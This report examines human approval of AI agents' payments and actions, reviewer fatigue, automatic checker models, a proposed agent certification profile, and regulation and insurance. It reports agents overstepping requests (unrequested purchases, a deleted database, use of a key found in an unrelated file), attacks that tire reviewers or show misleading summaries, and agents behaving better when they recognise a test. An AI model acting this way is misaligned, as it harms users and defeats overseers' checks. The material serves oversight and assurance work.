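*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported a version with 40 people, in which the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Participants detected failures very well when they only had to watch the gauges. A clerk who sets aside short periods for approvals might therefore review payments better than one who approves them between phone calls.

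### How often people approve without looking

Much of the recent evidence comes from programmers, whose coding agents often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are safe. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

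Anthropic then tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approvals with its own automatic checker. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, so people may do better when their own data or money is at risk.

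People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones, but about a third of them let the assistant buy an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass. The catch rate may be higher partly because more than a third of the actions were unrequested and because the approval requests described each action in plain language.

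Clear descriptions matter because even an attentive reviewer can't judge a request she doesn't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the command's effects clear. Alexey Grigorev, for example, approved the command that deleted his course database because he thought it would delete only duplicates.

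Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to check requests less closely. The results are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

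Experienced users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may work for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but interrupting the agent won't reverse a wire transfer that has already settled.

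Thieves could take advantage of tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### How a better agent can get worse reviewers

Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes errors on 1 per cent of its 10,000 monthly payments, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of them. The number of bad payments that go through is:

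10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 40

If a new model cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent and reviewers stayed equally alert, only 4 bad payments would go through. But reviewers may grow less alert as errors become rarer. The table shows the results for some assumed catch rates.

| Agent's error rate | Errors made | Share caught | Errors caught | Bad payments that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
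| 0.8% | 80 | 40% | 32 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

In the second row, a slightly better agent leaves the wholesaler worse off, because its reviewers relax by more than the agent improves. A large enough improvement can't have this effect. Once the error rate is below 0.4 per cent, the agent makes fewer than 40 errors in total, so the company does better than before even if its reviewers catch nothing. At that error rate, however, the reviewers may be adding very little.

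Experiments on visual search support the idea that people miss more when there is less to find. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half of all cases, but 30 per cent when they appeared in 1 per cent of cases. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has shown that invoice clerks' catch rates fall by the same amount, and checking an account number against a list is a different task from spotting a weapon in an X-ray.

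The cause of the misses is also in dispute. Caruso and colleagues attribute them mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a rare target, while *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes them to lapses of attention. Shorter sessions should help if attention is the main problem, but showing people more errors may work better if they have come to expect that nothing is wrong.

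### Measuring whether reviewers notice

A company's approval records can help show whether its reviewers are checking payments. If a clerk clears the month's 10,000 payments in a single eight-hour day, she has spent an average of less than three seconds on each. Edits show that she reads at least some proposals. To interpret her rejection rate, the company needs a separate check of how often the agent is wrong. If 1 per cent of payments are wrong and she rejects only 0.1 per cent, she is catching at most a tenth of the errors.

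Hsu and colleagues would classify a deployment by what these records show, regardless of what its settings require. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as one that handles the whole task, with a person only as backup. By this rule, the furniture maker's agent in effect acts alone on every invoice the clerk approves this way, and the company needs much the same evidence about the agent as it would if nobody approved payments.

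A company can measure this more directly by planting errors. Its software alters a copy of a real invoice, perhaps by changing the bank details, and puts it in the clerk's normal queue. The software blocks the payment whatever she decides and records whether she noticed the error. Many countries require something similar at airports, where a system called Threat Image Projection adds fictitious weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. A US screener whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training.

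The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If the wholesaler plants 100 and its reviewers catch 60, the estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. The furniture maker, with 200 invoices a month, could plant five a month and have a similarly rough estimate after a year.

Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 per cent of the real trials contained a T. Adding 50 trials with a known target, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the real trials. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared more often in the added trials. A company that plants only wrong amounts may therefore do little to help its clerks spot forged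 bank details.

This benefit complicates the measurement. If the agent makes 10 real errors a month and the company plants 100 more, reviewers see 11 times as many errors as they otherwise would. Their measured catch rate may be much higher than it would be without the test, so the company could rely on that rate only if it kept planting errors. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over the simpler method of having two people read each scan.

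### Alternatives to approving everything

**Requiring approval only for large or irreversible actions** gives reviewers more time for each decision. Checking all 10,000 payments for 30 seconds each takes the wholesaler's clerks 83 hours. If they check only the 500 that are large or go to a new account, they can spend five minutes on each and finish in 42 hours.

But fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Another group in Yan's experiment first set rules for whether the assistant could take certain kinds of action, such as spending money, without asking, only after asking, or not at all. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules and received about 11 requests instead of 18. Yet when the assistant asked to take actions they hadn't requested, they approved 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the group that was asked about every action. Setting the rules may have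 made them feel safer, but Yan didn't test that explanation and didn't assign all of this group's participants at random.

**Checking a sample afterwards** suits work that a company can undo, such as sorting transactions. A clerk who thoroughly checks a random 5 per cent of payments will find about 5 of the 100 errors in the first row of the table, but she will learn roughly how often the agent fails. Sampling requires a record of what the agent did, and only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing agents' actions.

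A second model can check every action. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves.

The checker did less well in an earlier test on real cases. It missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

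The checker is itself a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the agent, as the chief executive agent did in Anthropic's office shop. People can share them too. In the large study, the human testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed, or about 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of all the dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both the checker and a person would have raised the catch rate from the checker's 89 per cent to just under 90 per cent.

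A checker that refers suspicious actions to a person can also fail because the person may approve them anyway. In a third version of Yan's experiment, a model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46 per cent of them. A checker that blocks a payment until someone has called the supplier might work better than one that only requires another click.

**Handover on request** lets the agent work alone until it needs help. This depends on the agent predicting when it is likely to be wrong, which the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests did barely better than chance. The person must also be ready to take over. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to learn what the plant was doing. A clerk can take that long over a puzzling invoice, but an engineer called to a half-finished server repair may not have the time. Hsu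 and colleagues therefore propose measuring how long a person takes to gain competent control, as well as how quickly they respond.

### Weighing the cost of review

Checking a payment is worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed its cost. With an error rate e, a catch rate c, an average loss L and a review cost r per payment, that means:

e × c × L > r

At $30 an hour, a 30-second check costs 25 cents. In the first row of the table, with an average loss of $400, the check prevents $2.40 of losses per payment, so the wholesaler should keep it. In the last row, it prevents only 4 cents of losses per payment, which is less than it costs.

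The million-dollar error, which happens once in 100,000 payments, could change this answer. Even if reviewers caught 5 per cent of such errors, checking would prevent another 50 cents of losses per payment. But if the bank's cap already stopped 99 per cent of them, the same checks would prevent only another half a cent per payment.

Review also takes effort that this formula leaves out. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision tasks were very or extremely demanding. Tired reviewers may work more slowly or miss more errors.

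A thorough four-minute check costs $2, which is all the wholesaler saves by delegating an ordinary payment. The check can still be worth its cost on a large payment. If paying the furniture maker's $18,400 timber invoice carries a one-in-1,000 chance of sending the money to a thief, a check that catches 60 per cent of such frauds prevents an average loss of about $11.

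## Proposed standards for certifying an agent, and what regulators require

The furniture maker could test its agent, cap the agent's payments and check that its clerk reads what she approves. Its bank or insurer would still struggle to judge these measures, because companies have no common way to describe their agents. Banks and insurers need assurance, which is evidence that a deployment will stay within stated bounds, presented so that others can check it.

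The Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues published as a working draft in September 2026, is a detailed proposal for certifying agents. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, sponsors the project. Most existing rules and certificates cover how a company manages AI, but a well-managed company can still have a faulty agent.

### What a profile claims

Each profile covers one deployment and claims that it works reliably within a stated boundary. Hsu and colleagues write the boundary for a deployment D as:

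S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the agent's level of independence, and O is its operational design domain, the setting it works in. A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The full profile adds the evidence, the minimum safety requirements, the conditions that end the claim, and the signatures of the people who vouch for the claim.

The profile also records whether each piece of information was measured, compared with the live settings, copied from a signed document or only vouched for. If the furniture maker's policy gives the agent read-only access to supplier records but the agent's login allows it to edit them, the profile must show the conflict.

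### Five tiers of independence

An agent's tier depends on what it does and on who or what takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | What takes over | Example at the furniture maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but cannot act | Nothing, because a person does the task | Reports that an invoice matches its order |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | That person | Fills in one payment form when the clerk asks |
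| T2 | Carries out several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person approving | Prepares a payment and waits for the clerk |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set danger signs | A person, after a handover | Pays routine bills and asks about a changed bank account |
| T4 | Works within software-enforced limits, with no approval at the time | The system, by entering a tested safe state | Pays bills under a cap and loses its bank access after a fault |

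A deployment with no clear boundary or fallback gets the label U, for "unprofiled". The company must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

A T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose supervisor has stopped paying attention.

### Twelve classes of action

The profile lists both permitted and forbidden actions, using twelve classes.

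| Class | Example | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up a transaction | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Compare two sets of records | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft | Write an email for a person to send | Yes |
| A4 Recommend | Send a case to the right team | Yes |
| A5 Write internal records | Add a note to a customer's file | Yes |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case or merge new code | Partly |
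| A7 Communicate outside | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and the filing has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and the change can create further risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent or give it credentials | Varies, and the agent's reach can grow |

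A group of agents can do something that none could do alone. If one reads an invoice, another prepares the payment and a third submits it, the group can move money. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify and test the group as a whole.

The table understates the risk of giving an agent read-only access. A1 has "nothing to undo" only because the draft leaves out data theft. A separate entry in the profile records how sensitive the agent's data is, so a comparison of two read-only agents should include that entry as well as the class.

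### The setting and the controls

The setting includes the use, the data, the customers, the country and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses in financial services, from handling complaints to repairing failed wire transfers. Paying a company's own suppliers isn't among them, so the furniture maker would have to define that setting itself. Its agent would also have to recognise when a request falls outside the setting, then stop or pass it to a person.

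The draft lists 55 controls in six layers:

- **Model:** the agent writes a plan before acting, reports uncertainty and refuses work outside its job.
- **Tools:** the agent has narrow permissions, payment caps and logins that expire.
- **Scaffold:** software logs every action, requests approvals and limits the length or cost of a session.
- **Environment:** the company separates test systems from live ones and can reverse changes.
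- **Links between agents:** software limits which agents can delegate work or share credentials.
- **Platform:** where a company builds many agents on one system, it registers them and controls new versions.

Controls in the model layer depend largely on the model behaving as intended. A profile that listed only those would contain no hard limits.

### Three levels of evidence

The form stays the same at every level, but the evidence gets stronger.

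| Level | How the company gets its evidence | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | Software compiles its documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result | "This is what we believe we have deployed" |
| 2, Validated | The company tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests | The same, on the word of an outsider |

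Independence, setting, actions and controls each get their own level, and the lowest becomes the overall level:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an assessor tests the furniture maker's agent thoroughly but accepts the bank's description of the payment cap without trying to exceed it. The levels are 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the profile as a whole gets the lowest, Level 1, so that good evidence about the agent doesn't hide weak evidence about the cap.

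An assessor could also run the agent in a shared test environment with hidden, changing scenarios. The results would let a bank compare agents from different companies but wouldn't add evidence about how an agent behaves in its real job. Hsu and colleagues therefore record them separately from the three levels.

### A profile for paying supplier invoices

The draft gives two full examples, an agent that writes code and one that reviews financial-crime alerts. Both are at T2, and neither moves money. The profile below applies the framework to a harder case, the furniture maker's agent, with limits chosen for illustration.

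| Part of the profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tier | T4 |
| Setting | US dollar invoices of up to $5,000 from suppliers on file, where the order and delivery record match |
| Permitted actions | Read and compare records (A1, A2), send problems to the clerk (A4), mark invoices as paid (A5), hold a payment (A8), release a payment (A9) |
| Forbidden actions | Change bank details (part of A5), write to suppliers (A7), file tax returns (A10), change permissions (A11), use other agents (A12) |
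| Controls | Bank-enforced caps of $5,000 per payment and $10,000 in any 24 hours, a list of approved accounts that the agent can't edit, and a log of every action |
| Safe state | The bank suspends the agent's login, unpaid invoices wait, and the clerk gets an alert |
| Expiry | One month, or any material change before then |

T4 suits this job because an unpaid invoice can usually wait until the next morning. If the company instead relied on the clerk to rescue a payment halfway through, the agent would be at T3, and the company would have to measure how quickly she could take over.

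Class A5 is too broad for this agent because it covers both marking an invoice as paid, which the profile has to permit, and replacing a supplier's bank details, which it has to forbid.

The agent also can't email suppliers, so it can't agree to a year of timber deliveries. This is less convenient for the company because the clerk must handle every dispute.

**Floors** are pass-or-fail requirements that good results elsewhere can't offset. The furniture maker would refuse to issue the profile if, in any test, the agent:

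- tried to pay an account outside the approved list;
- paid the same invoice twice;
- tried to change bank details, permissions or its own cap;
- marked an unpaid invoice as paid; or
- kept its bank access after a fault that should have suspended it.

An attempt counts as a failure even if the bank blocks it and no money is lost, because it shows what the agent might do if the control failed. Hsu and colleagues use the same rule in their examples.

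The company would then test ordinary work, faults, fraud and temptation:

| Scenario | Correct response | Different cases |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary matching invoice | Pay the right amount once | 600 |
| A wrong total or missing delivery record | Hold the payment and alert the clerk | 300 |
| An invoice in euros, from a new supplier or above $5,000 | Leave it to the clerk | 300 |
| The bank's website times out after a payment | Check whether the money went out before trying again | 300 |
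| Forged bank details or hidden instructions | Hold the payment and alert the clerk | 300 |
| A payment that would make the agent miss a cash target | Pay it, or report the conflict truthfully | 300 |

Running 100 of the ordinary invoices four more times would show whether the agent is consistent, and would bring the total to 2,500 runs.

The standard can allow some ordinary mistakes. Suppose the furniture maker calculates, as the wholesaler did, that it can accept errors on 1.5 per cent of payments. If the agent makes no more than three mistakes on the 600 ordinary invoices, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below that limit. In each of the other scenarios, 300 cases without a failure would support a failure rate below about 1 per cent for similar cases. Because thieves can change their methods, the company would still depend on the caps and the approved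 accounts to protect it from fraud.

The profile would become void if the vendor changed the model in a way that could affect its behaviour, or if the company gave the agent email, a wider login or a larger cap, or began sending it invoices in euros. A redesign of the bank's website might require repeating only the time-out tests. Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled which changes need a full retest and which need a partial one.

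### The numbers left to each institution

The framework sets no universal failure rate. The two worked examples require the agent to recognise the limits of its job "above the mandatory threshold", but don't give the threshold. Each institution also chooses its payment caps, the number of test runs and the evidence it needs that people read what they approve. Both examples expire after a month, though another profile could set a different period.

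Hsu and colleagues require companies to set the minimum levels before testing starts. They also report consistency, robustness and other qualities separately instead of combining them into one score.

This flexibility is reasonable, because wrong payments of $1 million should be rarer than wrong payments of $50. But two companies could both have Level 2 profiles after very different tests. A floor of zero failures also gives a company a reason to test less, because an agent that breaks the floor in 0.5 per cent of cases has a 78 per cent chance of failing a test with 300 cases, but only a 14 per cent chance of failing one with 30. A bank reading a profile should therefore check the number of cases tested before the level.

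Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues at Princeton favour more guidance. Their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent to the US standards body NIST in March, recommends minimum reliability scores before an agent leaves a test environment. They asked NIST to vary reliability requirements by use, as industrial safety standards vary them by the harm a failure could cause. A chatbot that handles financial transactions, for example, would need higher scores than an internal research assistant.

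They also estimated that agents running critical infrastructure alone would probably need to be between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent reliable, and wrote that no current agent came close. By the rule of three, supporting the higher figure would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. The furniture maker does not need such high reliability if its bank limits each loss.

### What regulators and standards bodies examine

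Most existing schemes examine something other than a particular deployment.

| Scheme | What it examines | Status for agents |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, SR 26-2 | A bank's models and how the bank manages them | Excludes agents |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | The financial institution | Include agents and take effect in stages from October 2027 |
| Singapore's SAFR framework | Each action, just before the agent takes it | Voluntary |
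| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, according to their use | Binding, with the heaviest duties for high-risk uses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Voluntary certificate |
| UK financial rules | The firm and its senior managers | Binding general duties |

**United States.** In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of statistical and other quantitative models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their general risk management to choose suitable controls for these systems.

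The exclusion matters less because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Supervisors can still act against a bank whose poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. A bank could also apply the guidance's main ideas to its agents, such as testing before first use and having independent experts challenge the results. But banks have no agreed description of good practice for agents.

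The agencies planned to ask for public comments on generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

Meanwhile, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that federal regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, now have a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal approach of leaving agents out.

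**Singapore** has gone further, with guidelines that its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued in October 2026 for all financial institutions. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that they cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks from October 2027, and the requirements for controls throughout an AI system's life follow a year later. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions remain accountable for AI that outside companies supply. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

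MAS and industry partners also published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a design for checking each action before an agent carries it out. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, it has four parts:

1. **Identity.** Software checks that the action comes from a registered agent.
2. **Rules.** It retrieves the limits that apply, including the institution's policies and the customer's instructions.
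3. **Decision.** It denies the action, escalates it, carries it out automatically or marks it "observe".
4. **Record.** It adds the decision to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

At the furniture maker's bank, such a system might automatically pay a matching $400 invoice, send the $18,400 timber invoice to a manager and deny a payment to an unknown account. It can enforce the boundary in a profile, and its log can supply evidence for the next profile. But it can't show that the $400 invoice was genuine unless its rules include a reliable way to check. SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

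In November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give agents their financial logins. Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reported that MAS would develop a "know your agent" protocol, under which a bank would receive details of an agent's identity, owner, authority, instructions, origins and reliability before deciding what to let it do. A profile could supply the evidence of reliability, and a secure digital identity would show that the agent contacting the bank was the one the company had tested. MAS is also setting up a trial in which agents move companies' money within limits set by the company and its bank.

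In its guidance on agents outside finance, Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. This approach fits the evidence on tired reviewers better than a rule that only requires someone to click "approve".

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations identify and manage risks, but it sets no failure threshold for agents. According to Hsu and colleagues, NIST's newer AI Agent Standards Initiative prioritises security testing, agent identity, and ways for different systems to work together. These standards could make profiles easier to produce, but proof of an agent's identity does not show that it pays invoices correctly.

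**The EU AI Act** sets duties according to how a company uses an AI system. High-risk systems need risk management, logs, human oversight and an assessment that they meet the Act's requirements. The high-risk list includes judging people's creditworthiness and recruiting staff, which Andon Labs' agent did when it recruited baristas for a café in Stockholm. Paying suppliers is not on the list. These duties take effect in stages, so a company has to check which ones already apply.

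Unlike the profile, the Act has no scale for how independently an agent acts, even for high-risk uses. Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act requires human oversight but provides no measure of how reliably a particular deployed agent works.

**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for managing AI. An accredited outside body can certify that a company has suitable responsibilities, procedures and records. A certificate would give the furniture maker some confidence in how a vendor manages AI, but it would not show that the vendor's agent avoids paying invoices twice.

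**UK regulators** have relied mainly on general duties. Senior managers at financial firms are personally accountable for the areas they run, whether people or software do the work. The Bank of England's model risk principles, which took effect for large banks in 2024, covered AI models and, unlike the US guidance, did not exclude agents. In October 2026, the Bank was also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to Anand and colleagues. These measures apply to the institution, so a bank must still decide how to test each agent.

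### Insurance and private certificates

An insurer has a financial reason to care whether an agent is safe, and might demand better evidence than a busy regulator. To set a price, it needs to estimate how often losses happen and how large they can be. The furniture maker's caps make the size easier to estimate. If the clerk checks the account every day, a thief who controls the agent can take about $10,000 before she notices. An insurer could cover that loss while knowing fairly little about the agent.

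The frequency of losses is much harder to estimate, because companies seldom publish what their agents lose or how many payments they make. An insurer must also allow for a single attack hitting many customers at once because they use the same agent.

Standard insurance policies may not cover these losses. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in their coverage. The report also found that the number of US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Those cases concern many kinds of AI, so the figure explains why insurers are worried but doesn't measure how often agents lose money.

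Some insurers have gone further and excluded AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover other people's claims for injury or damage. To recover a payment to a thief, the furniture maker would more likely turn to crime or cyber insurance, where coverage may depend on whether an employee sent the money or a person was deceived.

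In 2025 the specialist insurance startup Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It assesses the tool before covering it. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a certificate for agents that combines an audit with technical tests and can support an insurance policy. It comes closer to testing an agent than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Even if the vendor holds it, the furniture maker must still test its own logins, caps and supplier records.

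Before relying on an insurance policy, the company should ask whether it covers payments that software released, theft by someone who deceived the agent rather than an employee, and losses that follow a model update. It should also ask which tests and controls the insurer requires, because a missed retest could give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

### Whether profiles would work in practice

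Nobody has yet shown that an agent with a good profile has fewer accidents. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open question. They plan to first check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words, and then have institutions produce profiles for real agents. They would stop if the profiles proved expensive or didn't help anyone make decisions.

**Cost** is a serious problem for small companies. If an agent saves $2 a payment, the wholesaler saves $20,000 a month and the furniture maker only $400. At an assumed 10 cents a run, 2,500 test runs would cost $250. Five hours of staff time at $30 an hour would add $150, bringing the total to a full month of the furniture maker's savings. An outside assessor who charged $10,000 would cost the wholesaler half a month's savings, but the furniture maker more than two years' worth.

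Vendors could reduce the cost by testing common parts once and sharing the results. Hsu and colleagues would accept those results as evidence, though each customer would still need its own profile. Companies that build many agents on one platform could also test the platform's limits once. But if those limits failed, every profile that relied on them would become void.

Self-reporting is weak evidence for outsiders, but a Level 1 profile can still be useful inside a company. A company that compiles one could discover forgotten agents or permissions broader than its policy allows, but it could also miss the most dangerous permissions. A profile that listed only the credentials PocketOS had given its agent would have left out the key the agent found in an unrelated file. Finding that key would have required a search of everything the agent could read, or a test in the company's own system.

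Qualified assessors barely exist because the draft doesn't settle who would qualify. It also doesn't settle how to handle conflicts of interest or whether assessors should work on site, so Level 3 is still mostly a plan. If companies choose and pay their own assessors, a lenient one may win more business. Hsu and colleagues are considering a registry with checks on a sample of profiles, which could make leniency riskier.

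**Gaming** could start before an assessor arrives, if a company describes its agent as less independent than it is or repeats a failed test until the agent passes. The agent that breaks a floor in 0.5 per cent of cases would have about a 72 per cent chance of passing at least one of five 300-case tests. A profile should therefore report every attempt. Hidden scenarios would stop a vendor from training its agent on the answers, but the agent might still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

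**Frequent updates** make the expiry rule both necessary and burdensome. If a vendor changes its model every month and a full retest takes a week, the agent has no valid profile for about a quarter of the time. The furniture maker could have its clerk pay the bills during that week, or keep the older model if the vendor still offers it. Neither option works well when the update fixes a security flaw, because the company must choose between an agent with a known weakness and an untested one. It could lower the payment cap and run the fraud and time-out tests first, then restore the old cap once the updated agent passes the rest.
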